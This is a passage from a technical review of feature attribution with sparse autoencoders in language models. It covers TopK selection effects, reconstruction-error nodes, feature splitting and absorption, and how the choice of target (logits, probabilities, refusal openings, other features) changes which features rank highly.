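Suppose k is 2 and four features have preactivations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. Their margins are 2.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −2. An intervention in the layer below lowers the second preactivation from 3 to 2.8. The third feature is now selected instead, so the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A graph that keeps the original selection predicts a fall of 0.2 in the second feature and no change in the third.

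On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers, setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations on average. Even reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

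Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every preactivation, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top k again. Li compared its predictions with the true changes in activation. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change at all scores 1. These are some of the median errors:

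| Pair of SAEs | Feature set to zero, original selection | Feature set to zero, selecting again | Feature reduced by a tenth, original selection | Feature reduced by a tenth, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
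| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The last row uses SAEs that keep every positive preactivation, like those of Marks and colleagues. Zeroing a feature pushed at least one later feature across zero in 69 percent of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only about 5 percent of the squared change. A ReLU feature's activation rises gradually from zero, while a TopK feature's activation jumps from zero to about the cutoff. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, but the jump follows from the definition of TopK.

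The JumpReLU transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues fall between the two. A JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to its threshold, but it has its own threshold and doesn't compete with other features to be active. Its margin is simply the preactivation minus the threshold, but Li didn't measure any JumpReLU dictionaries. Li also used the full Jacobian between layers, without freezing attention or normalisation, so the results show the error from keeping the original selection of features rather than the total error of a published attribution graph.

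When Li removed all 16 active features together, selecting again no longer helped, because the linear prediction of the preactivations was too inaccurate. The median error was 0.670 with a new selection and 0.631 with the original one. Using integrated gradients with five points before selecting again reduced the error to 0.124. Someone who needs only the new activations can rerun the next layer, which is exact and was also faster. On an A100 graphics processor, 48 interventions at one token took 2.9 milliseconds by rerunning and 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph.

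The cutoff also affects comparisons between dictionaries. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random starting points and rewrote the features of one as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85 percent of the first SAE's graph, measured by squared edge weights among its active features. When Li allowed only the features that were active in the second SAE, the figure fell to 47 percent. Restoring the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed about three-quarters of the drop, whereas restoring a random 10 percent reversed 11 percent of it. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore look different just because different features narrowly passed the cutoff.

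### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li then tested whether the more accurate activations also predicted the model's output better. The prompts were phrases such as "The teacher near the tables", and the target was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. For each prompt, Li changed one layer-3 feature at the last token and recorded the effect on the target. Li then inserted the layer-4 activations that each graph predicted into an otherwise unchanged run and compared the effects. Li excluded interventions that hardly affected the target, which left 4,893.

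The average error was 0.146 logits with the original selection and 0.285 with the new one. The margin graph did worse than predicting no effect (0.237). It also did worse than a control (0.185) that kept the original selection and switched on the same number of inactive features at random.

Li's explanation is that swapping features changes the reconstruction much more than it changes the activation. In the four-feature example, the reconstruction loses 3v₂ and gains 2.9v₃. If the two directions are orthogonal, this change has length 4.2, although the activation may have barely moved. The reconstruction and the error term always add up to the activation, so the error term must then change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. Li inserted the new features but left the error term at its old value, so nothing cancelled the excess. The original selection predicts the features less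 accurately, but it changes the reconstruction only slightly, which is closer to the activation's actual change.

The measurements fit this account. Across the five public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction that came from entering and leaving features typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation did. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. Li had also planned to use a task of repeating a sequence of words, but dropped it because Pythia-70M couldn't do it reliably.

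The same problem arises when a prediction passes through features in a middle layer. Li predicted the effect of a layer-3 feature on layer-5 features in Pythia-70M by first predicting the change in layer-4 features and then passing the change in their reconstruction to the next layer. The error was 0.884 with the original selection and 0.999 with the new one. The error was still 0.996 with the exact layer-4 activations, so the feature predictions weren't the cause. When Li instead carried the change in the whole activation through both layers and converted it to features only at the end, the error fell to 0.053.

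This more accurate calculation doesn't identify which layer-4 features passed the effect on. A graph that identifies them also has to show how the layer-4 error term changed. The graphs of Marks and colleagues can include edges into error terms, but those of Ameisen and colleagues have no such edges, so their error terms stay the same whatever happens to earlier features.

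## Importance that falls on the reconstruction error

An SAE's error is usually a small part of the activation, but its attribution can be larger than that of almost any feature. This is possible because training penalises the squared length of the error ε regardless of its direction, while its attribution is g·ε, which depends on how far the error points along the gradient g.

In the first section's worked example, the gradient was (2, −1) and the error was (0.5, −1), for a score of 2. An error of (0.5, 1) has the same length, so its reconstruction loss would be the same, but its score would be 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Because the reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the output's gradient, an SAE can leave out a direction that varies little even if the output depends on it strongly.

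Measuring errors by their squared length also makes them look smaller than they are. Suppose an SAE without a bias outputs exactly 0.9 times the activation. The error then gets a tenth of the total attribution but has only 1 percent of the activation's squared length. Marks and colleagues report that errors account for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Taking square roots gives errors about 10 to 39 percent as long as the activation's typical distance from its mean.

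Part of the error's score may belong to features already on the list. If an SAE underestimates a feature's activation, the shortfall goes into the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2, were about 10 percent shorter than the original activations.

The error term also combines everything the dictionary misses into one item. If an SAE lacks 50 features that would each score 0.04, the error scores 2 and could rank first, although none of the missing features matters much. But if two missing features would score 3 and −2.9, the error scores only 0.1. Ablating the whole error wouldn't reveal them either, because it removes both at once. As with features, averaging over prompts can cancel the error's effects.

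### Adding the error back or leaving it out

A researcher can run the model with the error added back, so that later layers receive the original activation, or on the reconstruction alone. Suppose the target is f₁ · e + f₂, where the dictionary captures f₁ and f₂ but leaves e entirely in the error term. The activations are f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 4, and e = 3. With zero baselines, the two runs give these scores:

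| | Error added back | Reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the target | 10 | 4 |
| Attribution of feature 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Attribution of feature 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution of the error | 6 | n/a |

Feature 1's attribution falls from the highest to zero because the feature affects the target only in combination with e. Its activation hasn't changed. The ranking in the second column is correct for the model that runs on reconstructions, but that model gives a different output.

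With SAEs at several layers, the feature activations change as well, because the earlier reconstructions alter the input to each later encoder. Adding the errors back, with the stop-gradient and pass-through described earlier, preserves the original output and gradients. If a model leaves the errors out, as Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model does, its attributions could be for a word the original model wouldn't have produced.

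A sum of features may also behave differently from a real activation of similar size. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output, but the artificial ones lacked these plateaus. If reconstructions lack them too, the gradient in a run that uses the reconstruction could differ considerably from the gradient in a run that uses the real activation, even when the reconstruction error is small.

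Running the model on the reconstruction alone is still a useful test of whether the features are sufficient. For a single layer, the resulting drop in the target is the exact effect of ablating the error, and measuring it takes one forward pass. In the table's example, the drop is 10 − 4 = 6, which matches the error's score.

### What happens when the error nodes are gone

Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted agreement in Pythia-70M, although the errors weren't enough to preserve it without the top features. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. This is plausible because an attention or MLP error contains only what the reconstruction misses from one component's output, whereas a residual-stream error can include information from all the layers below.

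*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* looks more closely at the residual-stream error nodes in Gemma-2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The study first dropped prompts on which the model had no clear preference for the correct verb, because the denominator of the faithfulness formula can be close to zero on these prompts, which produces extreme values. Dropping them left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts and lowered the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.833 to 0.526.

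When the researchers then set the last token's residual-stream errors in all but the last two layers to their means, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through features that the later SAEs capture. For example, an error node in layer 12 may score highly because the model uses its information to compute a feature in layer 18. The experiment can't rule out other paths, because restoring these features could compensate for damage to a path that doesn't normally run through them.

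The errors also had a larger effect together than separately. Removing them from a few neighbouring layers in the first half of the model left faithfulness above 0.7, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3. For individual error nodes, attribution scores correlated almost perfectly with exact patching effects at the two token positions tested. Only the layer-24 error had an effect of the opposite sign, so summing the effects of all the error nodes would hide its opposing influence.

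The researchers suggest that these errors could hold features that the dictionaries missed, or older and weaker versions of features that the dictionaries captured. Their main hypothesis is cross-layer superposition, in which the errors hold unfinished versions of features that later layers complete. A reader of the post proposed a less interesting explanation, that the errors merely keep the activation within the range that later layers can process. But replacing an error with its value on the second prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the subject. Both explanations could be partly right.

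### Comparing SAE errors with random ones

If reconstruction errors were random noise, they would seldom line up with the gradient. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether they behave like random noise in GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens. He replaced activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. He then measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

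For the residual stream, the reconstructions increased KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. For attention SAEs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so if the changes were small, the residual-stream ratios correspond to logit changes about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large.

The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it wasn't caused only by correlated errors building up across the prompt. It also varied widely, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a typical random vector and many others doing far more. Token frequency had almost no correlation with the size of the gap, but a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too.

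Gurnee took the results as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, but acknowledged that the random vectors might be a bad comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a vector with a uniformly random direction lies mostly in directions the model hardly uses. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test with more realistic directions. They took the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and rescaled it to the length of the SAE error.

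They confirmed the gap Gurnee found for vectors drawn equally from all directions, but realistic directions generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors. The match was close at layer 6 for most of the SAEs they tested, but effects at other layers still differed considerably. The errors therefore affect the output about as much as ordinary differences between activations do. This is not unusually harmful for their size, but it is too large an effect to treat as a little noise when leaving the errors out of an attribution.

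Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output rather than the activation. These SAEs usually have large reconstruction errors that change the output very little. This is the reverse of the problem with ordinary SAEs and another reason not to judge an error's importance by its length. However, their feature directions didn't affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs, so a less important error doesn't guarantee more influential features.

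### What larger dictionaries leave behind

Engels and colleagues call the variance that SAEs don't explain "dark matter". They tried to predict it from the original activation with linear regression, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others.

The regressions explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. So an SAE's failures are fairly consistent, and it seems to miss some parts of the activation space almost entirely.

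The predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance for a fixed number of active features. In some other layers it fell somewhat. If the middle-layer trend continues, even a very large SAE of the same kind would leave a substantial error.

To see what the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error contain, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The researchers conclude that the predictable part contains more features that the original SAE hadn't learned. The differences are modest, so the split doesn't cleanly separate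 missing concepts from noise.

The unpredictable part still affects the model's predictions. Adding back one part at a time reduced the damage to those predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. This is an average over ordinary text, so on a particular prompt either part could line up with the gradient or be orthogonal to it. Because the dot product is linear, the two parts can be scored separately, and their scores sum to g·ε. A larger dictionary may be worth trying if the predictable part has a large score, but it may not help much if the large score comes from the unpredictable part.

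Engels and colleagues improved on the encoder by searching for a better combination of features from the same dictionary for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. They could also predict up to about 10 percent of the total error from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model. Connecting the error to earlier features in a circuit could therefore explain a little of it, but most would remain unexplained.

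### Error shares in attribution graphs

In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, error nodes affect later features but have no inputs, so every path back from the output ends at a prompt token or an error node. The rescaled edges into each node sum to 1, so the influence totals of all the tokens and error nodes also sum to 1. The error nodes' part of that sum is an error share for the whole graph.

Suppose a logit gets 70 percent of its input from one feature and 30 percent from an error node. The feature gets 60 percent of its own input from prompt tokens and 40 percent from an earlier error node. The logit's error share is then 58 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), although errors supply only 30 percent of its direct input. A graph can therefore have readable features near the output but explain little about where those features came from. Error nodes with opposite effects don't cancel in this share,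 but opposing effects within a single node do.

The error share can vary greatly between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals and lower-case letters, that the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back to the words that triggered them. They suspect that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. They could not have predicted this from the average error share on typical text. *circuit-tracer* includes error nodes in its graphs, so users can calculate the share for each prompt.

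Marks and colleagues noticed that errors generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and they suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. Unlike reconstruction loss, it would capture the part of the error that matters for a task. But a low share wouldn't show that the dictionary had found the right features. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reconstruction can appear to have converged when training compute is limited, while dictionaries from different random starting points still have very different decoder directions. Two such dictionaries could have equally small errors but give a reader different lists of features.

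### Splitting and absorption

Even with no reconstruction error, a concept can be missing from the top of the ranking because the dictionary divides it among several features. In feature splitting, an SAE learns many narrow features instead of one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become less general as the transcoder grew, so a larger dictionary can reduce the error but make splitting worse.

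Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the target on every prompt, but it is split across ten narrow features that each fire on a different tenth of the prompts. On any one prompt, the active feature scores 1 and is easy to find. Averaged over many prompts, each feature scores 0.1 and ranks below a single general feature that scores 0.2. If several narrow features fire on the same prompt, the concept can be hard to find even there. Five features that score 0.2 each have the same combined effect as one that scores 1, but a cutoff of 0.25 would remove them all.

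Adding up the scores of related features in the same layer fixes the arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into "supernodes". This takes a lot of work and probably loses information, and someone has to recognise which features are related, including those far down the list.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that doesn't fire on New York or Los Angeles, because those cities have their own features. On a prompt about Los Angeles, the general feature is inactive, so it scores zero with a zero baseline. The model may still use the fact that Los Angeles is a US city, but that information is part of the Los Angeles feature's decoder direction. The score for that feature then combines the effects of the city and the category, although its label mentions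 only the city.

*How do SAE circuits fail* considers whether absorption could also occur in features' effects on the output. For example, a feature that usually promotes words beginning with "E" might stay active on the word "Elephants" while another feature promotes those words instead. The study, which used limited data, argues that training doesn't encourage this. Absorption by activation lowers the sparsity penalty by reducing the number of active features, but moving an effect from one active feature to another doesn't. Ordinary absorption still affects attribution, because a feature that doesn't fire receives no attribution for its usual effect.

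### Reading the error score

A large error score means that the list of features leaves out a substantial part of the estimated effect. A researcher can check this by ablating the error and rerunning the model, using the same baseline as the attribution. If the ablation confirms the effect, the listed features may still be important, but they aren't a full explanation. The score doesn't show whether the missing part is one important feature, many small ones or activation that the SAE underestimated. Comparing tokens, using a larger dictionary or using one trained on similar text, as Muhamed and colleagues did, can help narrow this down.

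A small error score is weaker evidence, because cancellation or saturation can also produce one. Ablating the error is a good check for saturation but not for cancellation. To check for cancellation, a researcher can run a larger SAE on the same layer and look for new features with large scores of opposite sign. Comparing the average absolute error score with the average signed score shows whether effects cancel between prompts. If all of these results are small, the features probably account for most of the effect at that layer, although splitting and absorption can still make them misleading.

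The error's share of the total also depends on whether the total is signed or absolute. In the worked example, the error's score of 2 is 26 percent of the signed total of 7.8, but 20 percent of the total of the absolute values, 9.8. The signed share can exceed 100 percent if the features oppose each other. The absolute share avoids this, but it tends to make the error look less important, because opposing features each add to the total while opposing parts of the error cancel within its single score.

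## How the choice of target decides which features appear

Every feature's score and the error's share of the total depend on the target. Changing the target changes only the gradient and leaves the activation and the dictionary the same, but this can reorder the whole list of features.

### Adding and subtracting targets

The gradient of a weighted sum of two targets is the same weighted sum of their gradients. Since the score is proportional to the gradient, it follows the same rule for any numbers α and β:

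score for αm₁ + βm₂ = α × (score for m₁) + β × (score for m₂)

The first section's worked example used a target with the gradient (2, −1). Suppose a second target has the gradient (0, 1), and all baseline values are still zero.

| Term | First target | Second target | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Feature 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Error term | 2 | −1 | 3 |

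Feature 3 has the smallest score for the first target and the largest for the second. Feature 1 is still the most active feature, but its score drops to zero because the second target doesn't respond to its direction.

In the last column, feature 3 has a negative score although it raises both targets, because it raises the second one more. If it raised both equally, its score would be zero. If the targets are added instead, feature 2 scores zero because it lowers one target as much as it raises the other.

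Exact ablation follows the same rule, so it can't recover a feature that the subtraction removed. Computing signed scores for each answer separately takes one more backward pass and shows which features the subtraction will remove. The scores need their signs because feature 2, for example, has an absolute score of 1 for both answers, so subtracting the absolute scores gives 0 instead of −2.

### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

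Softmax turns logits into probabilities nonlinearly, so the scores can also change depending on whether the target is a token's logit, log-probability or probability. The score for the log-probability is the score for the logit minus the probability-weighted average of the scores for all logits. Multiplying this by the token's probability gives the score for the probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the model gives "sad" a probability of 0.7, "happy" 0.2 and "the" 0.1. A feature for emotion words in general has scores of 2, 2 and −1 for the three logits. These are its scores for several possible targets:

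| Target | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "sad" | 2 | 2 |
| Logit of "sad" minus the average logit | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability of "sad" | 2 − 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of "sad" | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Logit of "sad" minus logit of "happy" | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Probability of "sad" minus probability of "happy" | 0.21 − 0.06 | 0.15 |

The feature raises the logits of both emotion words equally, so its effect cancels in the logit difference. It doesn't cancel in the probability difference, because the same rise in both logits adds more probability to the word that is already more likely. Hanna and Mueller used a probability difference for sentences that mislead the reader. Marks and colleagues define their agreement target with log-probabilities, but a table in their paper writes it as a probability difference. The two definitions could rank the features differently.

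On a single prompt, it matters less whether the target is a token's log-odds, log-probability or probability. All three rise and fall together, so their gradients point in the same direction and rank the features identically. Averages over prompts can differ, because each scale weights the prompts differently. If p is the token's probability, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p times that of the log-odds, and the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times that of the log-odds.

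| Probability of the token | Weight with log-odds | Weight with log-probability | Weight with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When attribution scores are averaged over prompts, using log-probability as the target gives the most weight to prompts where the model was unlikely to give the answer, while using probability gives the most weight to prompts where the answer's probability was near 50%.

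### From one token to a whole completion

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a feature's score for the completion is the sum of its scores for the tokens. Summing favours small effects that persist across many tokens. A feature that adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each of 200 tokens scores 4, so it ranks above a feature that adds 1.5 to the log-probability of the one word that makes the answer false. A feature for tone could outrank a feature for content in this way, which is one possible explanation for OpenAI's "provocative" feature.

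Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking of features for one completion, but it can distort a comparison between two. If two completions share an opening sentence, its contribution normally cancels when their scores are subtracted. Suppose a feature scores 1 on that sentence, and the completions are 100 and 50 tokens long. After division, the sentence contributes 0.01 to one score and 0.02 to the other, so a difference of 0.01 remains.

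When the target is a completion, the researcher must also choose which tokens' features to score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the quantity scored, the output to explain, the generation process, what stays fixed and what can receive a score. The paper is about input tokens, but the argument applies equally to features.

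Its main example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", but the translation contains "noir" because the English sentence contains "black". In a test on 120 questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the attribution for the next token, compared with 25 percent for the question. Someone could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. The OpenAI study avoided this confusion by scoring only the prompt's tokens.

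### Another feature as the target

The target can also be the activation of another feature instead of an output, and the scores then estimate what made that feature active. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to explain features in image models. These models split an image into patches, keep a vector for each patch, and collect information about the whole image in one extra summary vector. Gu and colleagues trained one SAE on the summary vector at the last layer and another on the patch vectors one layer earlier.

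One study used a summary feature's activation as the target and computed the target's gradient at each patch. For each patch feature, it multiplied the feature's activation by the target's slope along the feature's decoder direction, took the absolute value, and summed the results over the patches with the largest gradients. Taking absolute values kept effects in different parts of the image from cancelling.

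For a photograph of a bird, the highest-scoring patch feature was a generic feature for "elsewhere", which helps indicate that an object is present. Features related to colour and shape also scored highly. The "elsewhere" feature resembles the generic features about trivia questions and places that appeared for Sonnet with some baseline tokens. A target feature lacks the obvious alternative to subtract that an output usually has, such as "happy" when the output is "sad". Subtracting the scores for a second summary feature might remove the generic features, but the subtraction would have to happen before taking absolute values.

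Gu and colleagues tested the lists by steering 128 summary features on five images each. They moved the patches along a combination of the top patch features' directions, turned the result back into an image and ran the model on it. With at least 32 patch features, this changed the intended summary feature more selectively than moving the patches directly along the gradient. In a separate check, the summary feature moved in the intended direction 87 percent of the time. These results support each list as a group, but they don't test whether the first feature on a list matters more than the tenth.

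An inactive feature's activation has zero gradient, so someone who wants to know why the feature stayed inactive would have to use its preactivation as the target.

### Features that no target can reach

With a zero baseline, a feature that is inactive on the chosen prompts scores zero for every target, however strongly the target would respond to it. The choice of target therefore only affects which of the active features appear. For example, attribution on polite requests can't identify a feature that fires only on threats, even if that feature would change the model's answer. A change elsewhere in the model could also activate an inactive feature, as Li found for features just below a TopK cutoff.

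Mueller recommends both ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. A component counts as a possible cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

### One opening word in place of a refusal

Researchers often use the first word or two of a refusal to represent the whole reply. In the Sonnet study, Templeton and colleagues used a request for help making an illegal drug, followed by a reply that began with "I". The target was the next word, "cannot". The feature with the highest attribution was a general harm feature, which fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

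This suggests that Sonnet's choice of "cannot" depended on recognising the request as harmful. But the target covers only one word after a fixed beginning, so the list could omit features that make the model open with an apology, change the subject or refuse after a helpful first sentence.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports figures for a similar proxy, the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama 3.2 3B. The phrase accounted for about 88 percent of the refusals among labelled replies to 11,000 prompts. On a balanced sample, the log-probability had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning it was higher for a randomly chosen refused prompt than for a randomly chosen answered one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the phrase's log-probability but little effect on whether the model refuses.

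The remaining 12 percent of refusals probably aren't a random sample. The study's labels distinguish direct refusals from those that redirect the user, refuse selectively or correct the request, and the last three seem less likely to start with "I can't". The target adds the probabilities of two versions of the phrase, because the apostrophe can be either of two characters. With only one version, a feature that only influenced the choice of apostrophe could have received a high score.

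The features that produce a response's opening can also differ from those that shape the style of the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares cases where a model declines to answer a question with cases where it answers wrongly. The study decomposed the direction associated with declining into SAE features, including ones for hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of them promotes the opening word that carries the causal effect, and it ranked fourth by how well it separated refusals from wrong answers. The study didn't rank the features by gradient, but a target based on the opening word would probably attribute more to that feature and less to the others.

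One prompt may also represent only one kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some refusal features shared across categories of request and others specific to one category. It reads features at the last token before the reply, where the model determines its response, so it leaves out features that respond to the request at earlier tokens. A broader study could use several categories of request, score features at every prompt token and compare whole refusals with whole answers, as the OpenAI study does with its pairs of completions.

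### Whether a target defeats the purpose of the dictionary

An SAE learns its features without labels, so in principle it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. One objection to attribution is that choosing a target brings the researcher's hypothesis back in. Marks and colleagues made a similar complaint about older methods that rely on curated examples of a behaviour, saying these methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer".

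In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) direct this criticism at circuit analysis, including work on SAE features. An explanation of one chosen completion may not apply to a paraphrase of it. They also found completions with similar meanings but different attributions, and completions with different meanings but similar attributions, neither of which would be visible from a single target.

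The argument for choosing a target is that most of the features a researcher finds without one are irrelevant to the question. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect one by one, so they searched with prompts chosen for particular topics. They describe attribution as essential for finding the features behind a model's answer about Kobe Bryant.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows that a broader search can yield little. The researchers made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, with the next word as the target, and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They read the ten rated highest and found two worth presenting. In one, the target was "Fork", following "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Many of the active features concerned rivers, although the sentence never mentions water. When the model continued writing,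 it named the Fork of the Flathead River. Probably nobody would have chosen this target in advance. But the researchers wrote the criteria for "interesting", so their expectations still shaped the result.

Both sides are partly right. A target fixes which output is being explained, but it only partly determines which features appear. The Bryant prompt turned up a Los Angeles area-code feature that nobody was looking for, and the profession classifier's gender features appeared even though the target was only profession. The objection is stronger for a narrow contrast like "Sacramento" minus "Albany", which removes some features before anyone sees them. Computing a gradient requires a target, so the practical question is how to choose one without deciding too much of the result beforehand.

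Cho and colleagues used the model's own answers as targets. They sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B and computed every prompt feature's attribution to each answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. They then grouped the answers by both meaning and attribution. This method had a lower combined error than grouping by either one alone in 94 percent of settings. That is weak evidence that the groups are correct, because the method is designed to reduce that error. Their steering tests examine more directly whether the features behind a group affect its answers. The researcher still chooses the questions, how finely to divide the answers and how much weight to give to meaning.

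### Letting clusters supply the targets

Marks and colleagues tried to find behaviours automatically in ordinary text. They took passages from the Pile where Pythia-70M correctly predicted the next token with high confidence. They clustered these passages by the model's internal activations, estimated effects or gradients, depending on the version. For each cluster, they scored features using a zero baseline, with the log-loss of the actual next token as the target. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone writing a prompt or choosing a pair of answers.

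Cluster 382 contains sequences that count upwards, such as chapter headings numbered 1, 2 and 3. Some features in its circuit detect a repeated pattern and copy the last number, while others go from a number to the next one. In cluster 475, the next token is "to" before a verb. Separate sets of features handle phrases like "They were excited to" and phrases like "They asked us to".

Each cluster looked like a single behaviour, but the circuits revealed more than one mechanism, a discovery that the choice of target didn't dictate. Averaging over a cluster can therefore hide features that serve only one of its mechanisms, much as it hides the parts of a split concept.

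The procedure still depends on several decisions:

- Every behaviour is the prediction of one token, so a refusal or a misleading argument can't be a target as a whole.
- The model must already predict the token correctly and confidently. This excludes its mistakes and the cases where it hesitates.
- The researchers excluded passages where the last token and its successor had already appeared together, because simple copying would otherwise fill many clusters.
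- They chose which internal information to cluster and which clustering method to use.

The confidence requirement is almost the opposite of the one in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which tried to avoid words the model was nearly certain of, so each search would tend to miss what the other finds. Confidence also affects the scores. In some experiments, Marks and colleagues required a log-loss below 0.1, which means a probability above about 0.905. At that level, the gradient of the log-loss is less than a tenth as large as that of the log-odds, and it shrinks further as confidence rises. With a single gradient, the least confident passages in the cluster would dominate the average. Integrated gradients reduce this problem if the model becomes less certain on the path to the baseline.

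Clustering by estimated feature effects would also be somewhat circular, because we would group passages by the features that seemed to matter and then identify those same features as important to the group. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of their clusters and circuits an important open problem. The examples they describe are ones they found interesting, so these examples don't show how many of the thousands of circuits are informative.

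Even a target found automatically can produce a circuit that leaves out part of the computation. In the circuit for cluster 382, a layer-3 feature that moves from one number to the next had no incoming connections. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target and kept the rest of the method the same. The new circuit contained features missing from the original. Layer-0 features detect particular numbers, layer-1 features detect lists of numbers, and layer-2 features detect lists in increasing order. Another group recognises the commas between the numbers.

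These earlier features help explain how the model recognises a sequence, but the first analysis left them out because their effects on the output were too small. The new circuit also has features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the cluster more than counting in general. Mueller warns that tracing every intermediate feature would soon make the graph unreadable, so someone still has to choose which ones to use as targets.
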